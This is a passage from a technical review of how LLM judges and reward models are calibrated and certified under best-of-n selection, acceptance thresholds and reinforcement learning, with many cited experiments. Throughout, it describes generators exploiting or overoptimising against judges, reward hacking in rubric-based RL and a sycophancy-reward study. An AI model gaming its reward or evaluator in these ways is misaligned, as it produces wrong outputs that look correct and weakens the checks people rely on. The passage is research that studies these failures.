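| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 0.076 |

These judges were unreliable on average, not only among the top scores. None was much better than chance at ranking correct programs above incorrect ones, and four were worse than chance. An ordinary accuracy test on programming problems would have shown this.

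The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and the share that included explanatory text outside the code was 13 percentage points higher. The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. The programs Eurus scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did.

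Most of these reward models, which date from 2024 or earlier, withstood selection from 32 responses, which is evidence against the claim that selection always defeats a judge. But 32 is a small number of responses, and none of the generators had been trained against these reward models.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that performance under standard best-of-n rises and then falls as n increases, while performance under a more pessimistic selection rule keeps improving. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies robot-control models, finds that as n increases, selection increasingly favours candidates whose predicted scores are too high.

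That finding about overrated winners is compatible with the PPE results, because an overrated winner can still be better than a random draft. V can keep rising while the winner's corrected score becomes less accurate. The PPE test measured whether selection helped, so it doesn't show that a map fitted on ordinary drafts stays calibrated on winners.

### A tail statistic and a cap on n

Gui and colleagues turn their analysis into an audit of the top scores. Their tail statistic is the average quality of the top-scoring eighth of responses (four of the 32 per prompt) minus the average quality of all responses. They compute it on half of the prompts. If it is negative, they cap n at the value that gave the highest accuracy on that half and test this choice on the other half. Otherwise they keep n at 32. The audit uses only the ranks of the scores, so a strictly increasing recalibration map doesn't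 affect it.

On held-out prompts, the cap raised accuracy by 0.092 on average for the six failing pairs. Across all 65 pairs the gain was 0.0085, with an interval from 0.0019 to 0.0168, and nearly all of it came from those six. For four of the six, the best n was 1, which means not using the judge.

The tail statistic had an AUROC of 0.98 for predicting where a cap would help, and plain ranking accuracy had 0.97. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the comparison has little power because the cap clearly helped in only 9 of the 130 half-datasets. The tail statistic should be most useful for a judge that ranks well overall and fails only at the top. Such a judge appeared in the simulations but not among the six failing pairs.

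The audit also needs about 8,000 labels, one for each of the 32 programs on half of the programming problems. Collecting that many is easy with unit tests but not with human raters.

A softer selection rule did about as well as the cap, with gains of 0.092 on the six failing pairs and 0.0068 overall. It picks a response at random, with better odds for higher-ranked ones, so a single overrated response is less likely to decide the outcome. In the robot study, soft selection helped only modestly. No single setting was best for every kind of error, because selection followed overestimated scores when it was too sharp and wasted useful information when it was too soft.

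If soft selection uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, recalibration can affect which draft is chosen. In the version that Khalaf and colleagues analyse, the probability of choosing a draft is proportional to exp(λ × score), where λ controls how strongly selection favours high scores. If the score is the log-odds, temperature scaling with T = 2 has the same effect as halving λ. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, chooses λ or n directly, using examples with both judge scores and true quality.

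### Correcting for length

A correction that uses more than the score can change how responses are ranked, so it can improve or worsen selection. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a published post-hoc correction for judges that overrate long responses. The correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts the curve from the reward. They used each of five reward models to choose the best of 64 responses from a small Llama model, with and without the correction.

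On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, which are the only ones best-of-n compares, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. On GSM8K, this within-prompt figure rose from 0.076 to 0.096, and the average accuracy of the selected answers was 61.2% with the correction and 62.1% without it.

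To see how this can happen, suppose that prompts calling for longer responses also tend to get higher rewards, so that rewards rise by one point per 100 words across prompts, but length makes no difference among responses to the same prompt. Subtracting one point per 100 words removes the overall correlation, but best-of-n now favours the shortest response to each prompt. The AlpacaEval results fit this explanation, since four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter responses to the same prompt. On GSM8K all five favoured longer ones, perhaps because harder problems have longer solutions and lower rewards, which would reverse the slope.

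The difference in accuracy is weak evidence of harm because most of it comes from one reward model, whose accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The other four changed by 0.6 points or less. On AlpacaEval, the correction slightly improved results for two reward models and slightly worsened them for two. A second method, which estimates the effect of length from long and short responses to the same prompt, reduced the within-prompt correlation for all five reward models on AlpacaEval and improved the results for four.

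The main claim of Lamparth and colleagues is that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards other biases that correlate with it, which they call reward bias substitution. The best-of-64 test can't confirm this, because the only feature it measured was length. Their direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model four times with a length penalty and four times without.

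With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence, but their figures support that explanation only loosely. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew mostly because accuracy fell, and the researchers didn't test whether the reward model's scores had come to depend more on stated confidence.

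Lamparth and colleagues' theoretical result is firmer. They prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that shifts it elsewhere or lowers quality, even if the test includes the true quality of every response. The proof uses four starting generators with the same judge, correction and test set. Training against the corrected judge has a different outcome for each generator, but the test results are identical. Developers using best-of-n can avoid this limitation by running the selection with and without the correction, labelling the winners, and comparing their quality and other features such as length and confidence. None of the 30 published works on bias correction they surveyed reported all the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed.

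Tests on fixed responses can still roughly predict the results of optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised against each. The reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-n worked and 0.61 with how well reinforcement learning worked.

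## Best-of-n experiments: certified acceptance thresholds

Best-of-n selection returns a winner even when every draft is wrong. To guard against this, a developer can accept the winner only if its score passes a threshold and otherwise send the problem to a human. The relevant error rate is then the selective error, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. A certificate is a threshold with a finite-sample guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration labels, the selective error is at most a target α.

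### How to certify a threshold

The developer labels a sample of outputs, one per problem so that they are independent. For one candidate threshold, let m be the number of labelled outputs that score above it and e the number of those that are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves that, for a given m, e follows a binomial distribution whose error rate is the true selective error. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the error rate at which e or fewer errors would have probability exactly δ. The threshold passes if this bound is at most α.

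Suppose 60 labelled outputs score above the threshold and 2 of them are wrong. With δ = 0.10, the upper bound on the error rate is 8.6%, so the threshold passes at a 10% target.

A developer who tries many thresholds on the same labels is more likely to find one that passes by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds tried. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.005 instead of 0.10, and the bound for the same 60 outputs rises to 14.5%, which is too high to pass. The developer uses the lowest threshold that passes, because it accepts the most outputs. If none passes, the procedure accepts nothing.

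*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) described an early procedure of this kind, which finds the threshold by binary search. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use two thresholds. A judge that is unsure of an answer searches the web and tries again, and abstains if it is still unsure. Their proof covers any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but their main method searches for the pair that accepts the most answers on the calibration data. They therefore also report a version with a Bonferroni correction, which can require a much larger accepted set. With 500 possible values for each threshold, there are 250,000 pairs. At a 10% target error rate and δ = 0.05, the smallest accepted set that can pass grows from 29 error-free answers to 147.

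A certificate also covers only the setting it was issued for. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which uses the same kind of test, warns that its guarantee holds for only one combination of model, domain, budget and target. A developer who reports certificates for ten settings has no guarantee that all ten hold.

### The minimum of 51 error-free cases

Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, works out how few labels can ever be enough. The easiest case is a threshold with no errors above it. If the true selective error were α, then m accepted outputs would all be correct with probability (1 − α)^m. With G candidate thresholds, this probability must be at most δ/G, so

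m ≥ ln(G/δ) / (−ln(1 − α)).

For α = 0.10, δ = 0.10 and G = 20, the right-hand side is 5.30/0.105, or 50.3, so at least 51 outputs must score above the threshold without a single error among them. The same formula gives the minimum for other targets at 90% confidence:

| Target selective error | One candidate threshold | 20 candidate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 24 |
| 10% | 22 | 51 |
| 5% | 45 | 104 |
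| 1% | 230 | 528 |

A single error raises the minimum number of accepted outputs from 51 to 72. If the error rate among accepted outputs is half the target, about 195 are needed.

These numbers count only accepted outputs, a subset of the labelled ones. One of Balaji's generators, Qwen3-8B, had 74 calibration problems and was wrong 8.9% of the time. At a target of 8.9%, the minimum is 58 accepted outputs, which leaves 16 to reject. The judge would have to give all of the roughly seven wrong answers scores among the lowest 16.

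When a generator's error rate μ exceeds the target error rate α for accepted outputs, any judge must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the outputs to meet the target, regardless of the number of labels (*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, 2026). For example, if 24 of every 100 outputs are wrong and the target is 10%, even a judge that withholds only wrong outputs must withhold about 16 of them.

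### Trust or Escalate

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) applied an exact binomial bound to language-model judges that choose the better of two responses, counting a disagreement with the human majority as an error. To measure confidence, they showed the judge examples of preferences from several human annotators, asked it to predict each annotator's choice, and averaged the results. If Mistral-7B was not confident enough, the comparison went to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5 was not confident enough, to GPT-4. The system abstained if GPT-4 was not confident enough either.

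The experiments use fixed-sequence testing to avoid a Bonferroni correction over thresholds. Testing starts at the strictest threshold and works down, using the full error allowance δ for each, and stops at the first failure. A false certificate requires the first bad threshold in the sequence to pass, which happens with probability at most δ, so δ need not be divided by the number of thresholds. The experiments do divide δ among the three judges.

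On Chatbot Arena comparisons, with 500 calibration labels, δ = 0.10 and a target of 85% agreement with humans, the system judged 63% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 0.85 met the target in 0.1% of splits. Choosing the lowest threshold at which observed agreement met the target, without a confidence bound, succeeded in 54%. A result near half is expected, because an observed error rate is about as likely to be too low as too high.

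Average agreement over the same splits was 85.8%, only 0.8 percentage points above the target. About 315 of the 500 calibration cases would have been accepted, and with that many the bound should leave an average margin of roughly 2.5 points. A 0.8-point margin is hard to reconcile with success in 91% of splits, so the reported success rates deserve some caution.

Jung and colleagues also calibrated on responses from one group of models and tested on responses from another. The system met its target in more than 90% of splits at every target they tried. This is useful evidence about what happens when the generator changes, but they divided the models at random, so neither group was systematically harder to judge, and they did not select responses by score.

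### Certificates that are valid but usually wrong

Balaji tested certificates with far fewer labels. Seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters wrote step-by-step solutions, mostly to GSM8K problems, and an answer key supplied the labels. The experiments used about 37,000 of these solutions. Each model had between 67 and 158 calibration problems, about as many as a person could grade by hand.

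The judges were five small classifiers, which Balaji calls verifier signals. The confidence signal uses the probabilities the generator gave its own words. The probe uses the generator's internal activations directly. The J-lens and the logit lens translate those activations into vocabulary words and track how the words change from step to step. The fifth signal uses numerical representations of the written text. Most results concern confidence, the J-lens and the probe, which together give 21 model-signal pairs.

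A target equal to the generator's own error rate would allow the standard procedure to accept every trace, so a useful target has to be lower. With the target at three quarters of that rate, the procedure accepted 5% of traces on average. For 15 of the 21 pairs, it issued a certificate in at most 10% of random splits.

Such rare certificates can be unreliable even though the procedure is valid. The guarantee limits the probability that the procedure issues a bad certificate to δ, and it counts every abstention as a success. If the procedure issues a certificate with probability P, then

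P(the certificate is wrong, given that there is one) ≤ δ/P.

If 1,000 developers each run the procedure with δ = 0.10 and 50 of them obtain a certificate, all 50 certificates could be bad, because the guarantee allows up to 100 bad ones on average. Balaji proves that this limit can be reached using a procedure that ignores the data, accepts everything with probability P and otherwise abstains. This procedure is valid if P is at most δ, but every certificate it issues is wrong when the generator's error rate exceeds the target.

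The standard procedure does look at the data, so Balaji simulated it on judges whose true selective error was known, with 20,000 calibration sets per setting and δ = 0.10:

| Generator's error | Judge's AUROC | Labels | Target | Certificate issued | Issued certificates that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 52% |
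| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 69% |

In every setting, the procedure issued a wrong certificate in at most 0.3% of calibration sets. But when the judge is too weak for the target, the few certificates issued come mostly from unusually lucky samples. For half of the wrong certificates in the last two rows, the true error exceeded the target by no more than about 12% of the target, which for an 8% target means a true error of at most about 9%.

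Balaji's own procedure issues certificates more often. It uses fixed-sequence testing with thresholds chosen from the training data, starting at one loose enough for the accepted set to exceed the minimum size. Starting at the strictest threshold would fail immediately if too few outputs scored above it. When the target was three quarters of the generator's error rate, the new procedure issued certificates in 28% of splits instead of 10% and accepted 16% of traces instead of 5%. In simulations with a generator error of 16% and a judge AUROC of 0.76, it needed about 200 labels to issue certificates for most calibration sets and about 500 to accept half of the traces. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 labels weren't enough to accept half.

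### Thresholds set on ordinary traces

To test selection, Balaji drew 32 traces per problem from two of the generators, using 149 new problems for Qwen3.5-4B and 243 for Qwen3-4B. The standard procedure set a threshold using ordinary traces from half of the problems. On the other half, the judge picked the best of n traces, for n up to 32, and accepted it if it scored above the threshold. The target error rates were 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B, slightly below the generators' error rates of 20% and 11% on these problems.

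The table covers the four pairs for which the procedure issued certificates in more than 2% of 1,000 random splits. The last three columns give the error among accepted traces divided by the target, so values above 1 are failures.

| Generator and signal | Certificate issued | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 3.1% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 13.6% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
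| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 9.3% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 4.5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |

All four pairs met the target on ordinary traces, but three missed it when the trace was the highest-scoring of 32 candidates, probably because the threshold stops filtering. Even if only 5% of the traces for a problem score above the threshold, the best of 32 passes 81% of the time. As n grows, the system accepts nearly every winner, so the error among accepted traces approaches the error among all winners.

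Balaji's figures fit this explanation. For the probe on Qwen3-4B, about 15% of accepted winners were wrong, while selection had raised the error among all winners to roughly 14%. The two confidence signals also had about the same error among accepted winners as among all winners. The probe on Qwen3.5-4B avoided the problem because selecting with it steadily improved the answers. Balaji reports that the error fell to 12%, already below the 16% target.

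Selection also shifts winners towards hard problems, which can lower their accuracy at a given score. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) proves that the accuracy of winners with a given score can't rise with n if easier problems tend to have higher scores and are answered correctly at least as often at each score. It also measured the effect of difficulty. Among responses that a 9-billion-parameter verifier scored between 0.8 and 0.9, 76% were correct on problems where competing responses scored low, and 98% were correct where they scored high.

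Despite these failures, the share of splits with both a certificate and an observed error above the target never exceeded 5.6%, well within δ = 10%. This isn't evidence that the guarantee held under selection, because the procedure issued certificates in fewer than 10% of splits for the three failing pairs. Their overall failure rate would have stayed below 10% even if every certificate had been wrong.

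The size of the increase is uncertain. Each pair's results come from 31 to 136 splits with a certificate, which reuse the same few hundred problems. A rise to 1.12 times a 10% target is about one percentage point. Splitting a fixed set of problems also makes certificates look worse, because a calibration half with unusually few errors leaves more of them in the test half. But that bias is the same for every n, so it doesn't explain why the error rises with n. The increase is far below the worst case for best-of-n, but both generators are small and neither was trained against these judges.

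### Calibrating on selected outputs

As with recalibration maps and conformal intervals, the remedy is to calibrate on labelled winners. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) develops this idea for conformal prediction under a wide range of selection rules. It cites a drug-discovery dataset on which more than 30% of the most promising-looking predictions were wrong, despite a nominal miss rate of 1%.

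Their method computes the conformal interval using only the calibration cases that the selection rule would also have picked. To find them, it swaps each calibration case with the selected new case and reruns the selection. The calibration cases that are selected after their swap form the reference set. Given that a new case was selected, it is exchangeable with the cases in its reference set, so the interval covers its label with probability at least 1 − α.

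Suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of 32 new answers to 32 different problems. The reference set consists of the calibration answers that score above the second-highest new answer. If all the answers come independently from the same distribution, this set contains on average about 61 of 1,000 calibration answers.

This shortcut doesn't work when the 32 answers are drafts for one problem, because they share its difficulty and aren't exchangeable with single answers to other problems. Balaji instead treats a problem and all its drafts as one case, runs best-of-n on every calibration problem, and uses the label of each winner. Calibration winners and new winners are then exchangeable, so the certificate is valid again for that generator, judge and n. This requires more drafts than before but no more labels.

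The certificate was valid but seldom available. The table shows the average share of winners accepted, counting an abstention as zero.

| Generator and signal | n = 1 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 0.087 | 0.222 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 0.054 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.026 | 0.000 |

The small number of labels causes much of the problem, since acceptance was already below 10% without selection. For the probe on Qwen3-4B, about 17 of the 122 calibration winners would be wrong, and a 10% target requires a threshold with at least 51 winners above it, all of them correct. Selection also likely makes such a threshold harder to find, because the wrong winners are the wrong answers the judge rated most highly.

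More labels would help where selection had improved the answers. With a true error of 12% and a target of 16%, accepting every winner is safe, but Balaji had 74 labelled winners, and an even chance of certifying this with 20 candidate thresholds would require roughly 550.

### Moving a threshold to another benchmark

A certificate also fails to detect a change of benchmark. Balaji applied the GSM8K judges and thresholds, without refitting, to the same generators' answers on science, common-sense and logic questions. The target was each generator's error rate on GSM8K. There were 72 combinations of generator, benchmark and signal. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the generator's error rate on the new benchmark was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below.

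A judge that scored the new answers at random would have produced almost the same pattern, with failures in all 45 harder cases and none of the easier ones. The median error among accepted answers was 94% of the error among all answers, so the thresholds barely lowered the error rate. OLMo-3-7B, for example, was wrong on 63% of the logic questions, and 62% of the answers that its probe accepted were wrong, against a target of 34%. The 72 cases come from seven generators, so they are not independent, but the difference between harder and easier benchmarks is too large for this to explain.

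## Training experiments: a frozen correction inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses a judge's score to change the generator, whereas best-of-n and acceptance thresholds use it only to choose among answers. The changed generator writes new answers, the judge scores those, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of steps. A frozen map therefore has to correct scores for answers unlike any in its calibration sample. In reinforcement learning, the size of a corrected score also determines how far each answer moves the generator's weights.

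### How a corrected score enters the update

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning raises the log-probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward. *SWE-RM* (2025), which describes a reward model for software-engineering agents, derives how miscalibration affects this update. It defines the calibration bias at a given score as the true success rate of outputs with that score, minus the score, and shows that this bias multiplies the gradient of the output's log-probability. When a judge's score is higher than the true success rate, training therefore pushes the generator too hard towards outputs with that score.

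Even with zero bias, the update can be wrong. In the earlier score band, sound solutions are correct 95% of the time and persuasive errors 15%, and a calibrated map assigns both 0.87. On average, each persuasive error receives 0.72 too much reward and each sound solution 0.08 too little. These amounts cancel when weighted by how common each kind is, but their effects on the generator don't, because the two kinds of solution move its parameters in different directions.

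The experiments below mostly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage. Only reward differences between answers to the same problem therefore affect training. If a judge overrates every answer to a hard problem by 0.1, the subtraction removes the error.

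Some versions of GRPO also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can magnify trivial differences. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, and the judge gives seven of them 0.02 and the eighth 0.06. Without the division, the eighth answer has an advantage of 0.035, while the only correct answer in a group of eight with rewards of 1 and 0 would have an advantage of 0.875. With the division, both have an advantage of 2.65, so training reinforces a slightly overrated wrong answer as strongly as a right one. Accurate low scores for hopeless answers limit the damage only if the training method preserves the scale of the rewards.

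Wang's runs used this division and Agnihotri and Kapoor's did not, which may be one reason why only their generator improved.

### The experiment with calibrated decision rewards

Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment is probably the strongest evidence so far that a frozen correction can keep working under some optimisation. Their judge is a language model with an added component, trained to return probabilities for a list of named options without writing any text. It receives a problem and an answer, but no reference solution, and assigns probabilities to "correct" and "incorrect". They run it twice, swapping the order of the options, and average the probabilities from the two runs.

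The Platt map has a slope of 1.036 and a shift of −0.556 in log-odds, so it mostly lowers scores. For example, 0.8 becomes 0.71 and 0.5 becomes 0.36. The 1,024 labelled answers came from Gemma 2, Llama 3, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, whereas the generator was Qwen3-1.7B. In each of 100 steps, the generator wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems from the MATH training set.

Agnihotri and Kapoor repeated the training with three other rewards and the same settings. The first was the answer key. The second was a coin flip, included because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve even with random rewards. The third was a "softmax judge", which uses the same underlying model but takes its scores from the probabilities the model gives to the option letters as the next word. They fitted a separate Platt map for this judge on the same labels. The table gives results on MATH500,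 a test set of 500 problems.

| Reward | Accuracy | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 837 |
| Coin flip | 72.8% | 863 |
| Softmax judge, corrected | 75.5% | 856 |
| Decision judge, corrected | 76.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 1,049 |

The decision judge did as well as the answer key, with a 95% interval for the difference from −1.75 to +1.50 points. Both produced the same lengthening of answers, so although longer answers are often a sign that a generator is exploiting its judge, the lengthening is weak evidence of that here.

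The results don't establish that a better-calibrated judge trains a better generator. The softmax judge had almost twice the calibration error of the decision judge, yet its generator scored only 1.3 points lower, and the interval for that difference includes zero. In 57% of groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so a better judge could make little difference there. The decision judge's advantage was clearest in groups with a single correct answer, where it ranked that answer first 59% of the time, against 52% for the softmax judge.

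### Calibration on the generator's own answers

Every run also checked each answer against the answer key and logged the result without using it for training. This gave 25,600 labels per run, far more than an ordinary audit could collect. On these answers, the decision judge had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the softmax judge. Its Brier score was 0.077, compared with 0.106, and its AUROC was 0.956, compared with 0.943.

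Throughout training, the decision judge's average score was 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, and the softmax judge's was 0.09 to 0.13 below. These gaps are lower bounds on the calibration error, so much of the 0.074 error comes from general underrating, whereas an exploited judge would overrate. But the 0.074 pools all 100 steps, and Agnihotri and Kapoor track only the average gap over time, which can hide offsetting errors. The calibration error over the last ten steps would be a better test for exploitation.

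It is also unclear how much the map contributed. Both judges had a Platt map, so the figures 0.074 and 0.141 compare two ways of reading a model's probabilities. No run used uncorrected scores, and Agnihotri and Kapoor don't report the uncorrected error on the generator's answers. On the calibration answers, the map reduced the decision judge's error from 0.084 to 0.048.

Only 36% of those calibration answers were correct, while the generator got more than 70% of MATH500 right. As in the transfers between tasks, a Platt map carries over the accuracy rate of the answers it was fitted on, which would explain why both judges underrated this generator. Since the maps lower nearly every score, the raw scores may have been closer to the truth during training. The softmax judge's map lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.69, while the decision judge's lowers it only to 0.85, so part of the difference in calibration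 error may come from the maps themselves. This would be easy to check, because the maps are invertible and Agnihotri and Kapoor say they will release every answer and reward.

The maps also behaved differently when Agnihotri and Kapoor applied them to fixed answers from the PPE benchmark in other subjects. The table shows calibration error before and after applying the map fitted on mathematics.

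| Subject | Decision judge, raw | Decision judge, corrected | Softmax judge, raw | Softmax judge, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Following instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Python programming | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

With the same method and labels, the correction helped the decision judge in all four subjects and hurt the softmax judge in all four. Whether a frozen map transfers evidently depends on the judge as well as on the change in answers. Even the decision judge's high scores were unreliable on programming, where only 74% of the answers with raw scores above 0.9 were correct.

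### Overconfidence on hard problems

On 1,758 of the 5,584 training problems, the generator succeeded in at most three of eight attempts. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained it on only these problems for 50 steps, again with the frozen map. In this run, corrected scores averaged 0.28 while true accuracy was 0.17, and the calibration error was 0.11.

The overconfidence probably came from the choice of problems. The judge accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout the run, so the generator doesn't seem to have found new ways to fool it. The direction of the error also fits this explanation, since the share of correct answers was now below the 36% in the calibration data instead of above it.

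An acceptance threshold would have worked badly here. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepted 65% of correct answers. If the 9% to 10% refers to the same threshold, about four in ten accepted answers were wrong, even though nothing suggests the generator was exploiting the judge.

The same issue may be present, but less visible, in the full training set. Hard problems make up 31% of that set. If the judge overrated them by 0.11 there too, it must have underrated the others by about 0.12, because its average was 0.05 too low. GRPO would remove most of this error because it compares answers to the same problem, but applying one threshold to all problems would not.

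Training on the hard problems raised MATH500 accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the answer key. The interval for the difference, −2.9 to +0.5 points, includes zero, but accuracy on the training problems was also lower, at 19.6% against 23.0% over the last ten steps. This run used a different reward from the main one, which added partial credit for the steps before the first error:

reward = r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress,

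where r is the corrected score and progress is the judge's estimate of the share of steps completed before the first error. A wrong answer with r = 0.2 and progress of 0.6 earns 0.44. On average, correct answers earned 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41. The difference of 0.32 is much smaller than the answer key's difference of 1, which may explain the slower learning.

Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the map on about 100 labelled hard answers. They haven't tested this in training, but refitting on 100 labels from programming problems reduced the calibration error on those problems from 0.142 to 0.090.

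### A short run with a strong judge

The main experiment used one generator, one random seed, and only mathematics problems with checkable answers. Two evaluations of the same intermediate version of the generator gave accuracies of 74.9% and 73.9%, so differences of a point or two mean little. The gain of 4.65 points over the untrained model is well outside that range.

The judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the generator, and its AUROC of 0.956 on the generator's answers was well above the 0.68 to 0.89 in Wang's experiments. A small generator may be unable to write errors that fool such a judge, with or without recalibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that a strong judge teaching a weak model could explain much of the benefit. An independent replication would be valuable because their company built the judge, and feasible because the judge is publicly available.

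The KL penalty did little to constrain the generator. Its weight was 0.001, so at the theoretical optimum, an extra 0.01 of reward would multiply an answer's frequency relative to another answer to the same problem by about 22,000. After 100 steps, the generator was still far from this optimum and its accuracy was still rising. The experiment therefore tests only the early part of optimisation, where the overoptimisation curve from earlier work can show no sign of a problem.

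### Longer runs

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed training for longer on medical and science questions. The judge decided which criteria on a list each response met, and a reference panel checked its decisions. One set of runs used GPT-4o mini as a weak judge, and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one.

On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the generator trained with the weak judge reached its best score of 0.293 at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The generator trained with the strong judge was still improving at the final checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. A 100-step test of the weak judge would have ended before the decline. The amount of learning per step differs between experiments, so step counts aren't directly comparable, but the late decline is a good reason not to extrapolate from Agnihotri and Kapoor's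 flat gap.

The strong judge also made many mistakes. When it began to credit the generator with meeting a criterion, the panel disagreed in 15% to 21% of cases in medicine and 19% to 28% in science. These rates didn't rise during training, so a generator can keep improving with a judge that is often wrong, as long as the errors don't become more common. The study measured the share of wrong credit, which is close to selective error, and did not test a recalibration map.

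*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic, and its subtitle describes post-training as "Robust to Erroneous Rewards". It examines whether a judge's agreement with a stronger judge predicts how well the trained generator performs. Agreement on held-out responses differs from calibration, and the study doesn't try to establish which errors lead to which training outcomes. That distinction matters under strategic shift because a rare error that the generator can learn to repeat may do more harm than a common one that it can't.

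### When the generator is also the judge

Some developers use the model being trained as its own judge. Reinforcement learning then changes the model's scores as well as its answers, so a frozen map can become wrong even for an answer that was in the calibration set.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives a reason to expect such changes. GRPO training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence in its own answers from about 0.88 to above 0.98, even though the reward came from an exact answer check, which left no learned judge to exploit. Accuracy improved, but measured overconfidence also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362. If confidence in verdicts on other answers rises in the same way, a map fitted earlier would receive scores bunched near 1, where it may have been fitted on few labels.

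In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to damage the calibration of Qwen3-8B. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus a bonus for confident language. After 750 steps, the model's calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the collapse described in the title did not occur in this experiment.

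Sahoo then fitted matrix scaling to each model on 200 labelled questions and tested it on the other 800. The error fell from 0.107 to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and from 0.101 to 0.060 for the original. A third model, fine-tuned on correct answers to trivia questions, had an error of 0.037 after correction. Sahoo interprets the difference between 0.042 and 0.037 as lasting damage from the sycophantic reward. But the original model, which never received that reward, had the highest error of the three after correction.

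These corrections used labels collected after training, so the result shows only that refitting can work after mild reward pressure. A test of a frozen correction would apply the correction fitted to the original model to the sycophantic model. The scores were also the model's confidence in its own multiple-choice answers, so the study provides little evidence about a separate judge under attack.

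### What developers of large models disclose

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that both generates and judges responses. For tasks that are hard to check automatically, the model scores responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. The paper calls the scores "highly robust" but gives no calibration figure to support this.

*Kimi K2* also uses the model's own judgements, but as rankings. The critic compares pairs of responses against several sets of criteria, and training continues to refine it on tasks with verifiable answers. For *Kimi K3* (2026), Agnihotri and Kapoor describe a judge that writes its own criteria and ranks responses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. A ranking doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but a developer could still check how often the preferred response is better and whether that rate changes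 during training.

According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, none of the three technical reports says whether the judge's scores are calibrated, and the Kimi K2 report lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work. The developers may have measured calibration without publishing it. If the judge kept training, a published figure would soon be out of date, because each new version would need fresh labels and possibly a new map. Refitting the map during training also changes the reward, which can set off the recalibration cycles described earlier.
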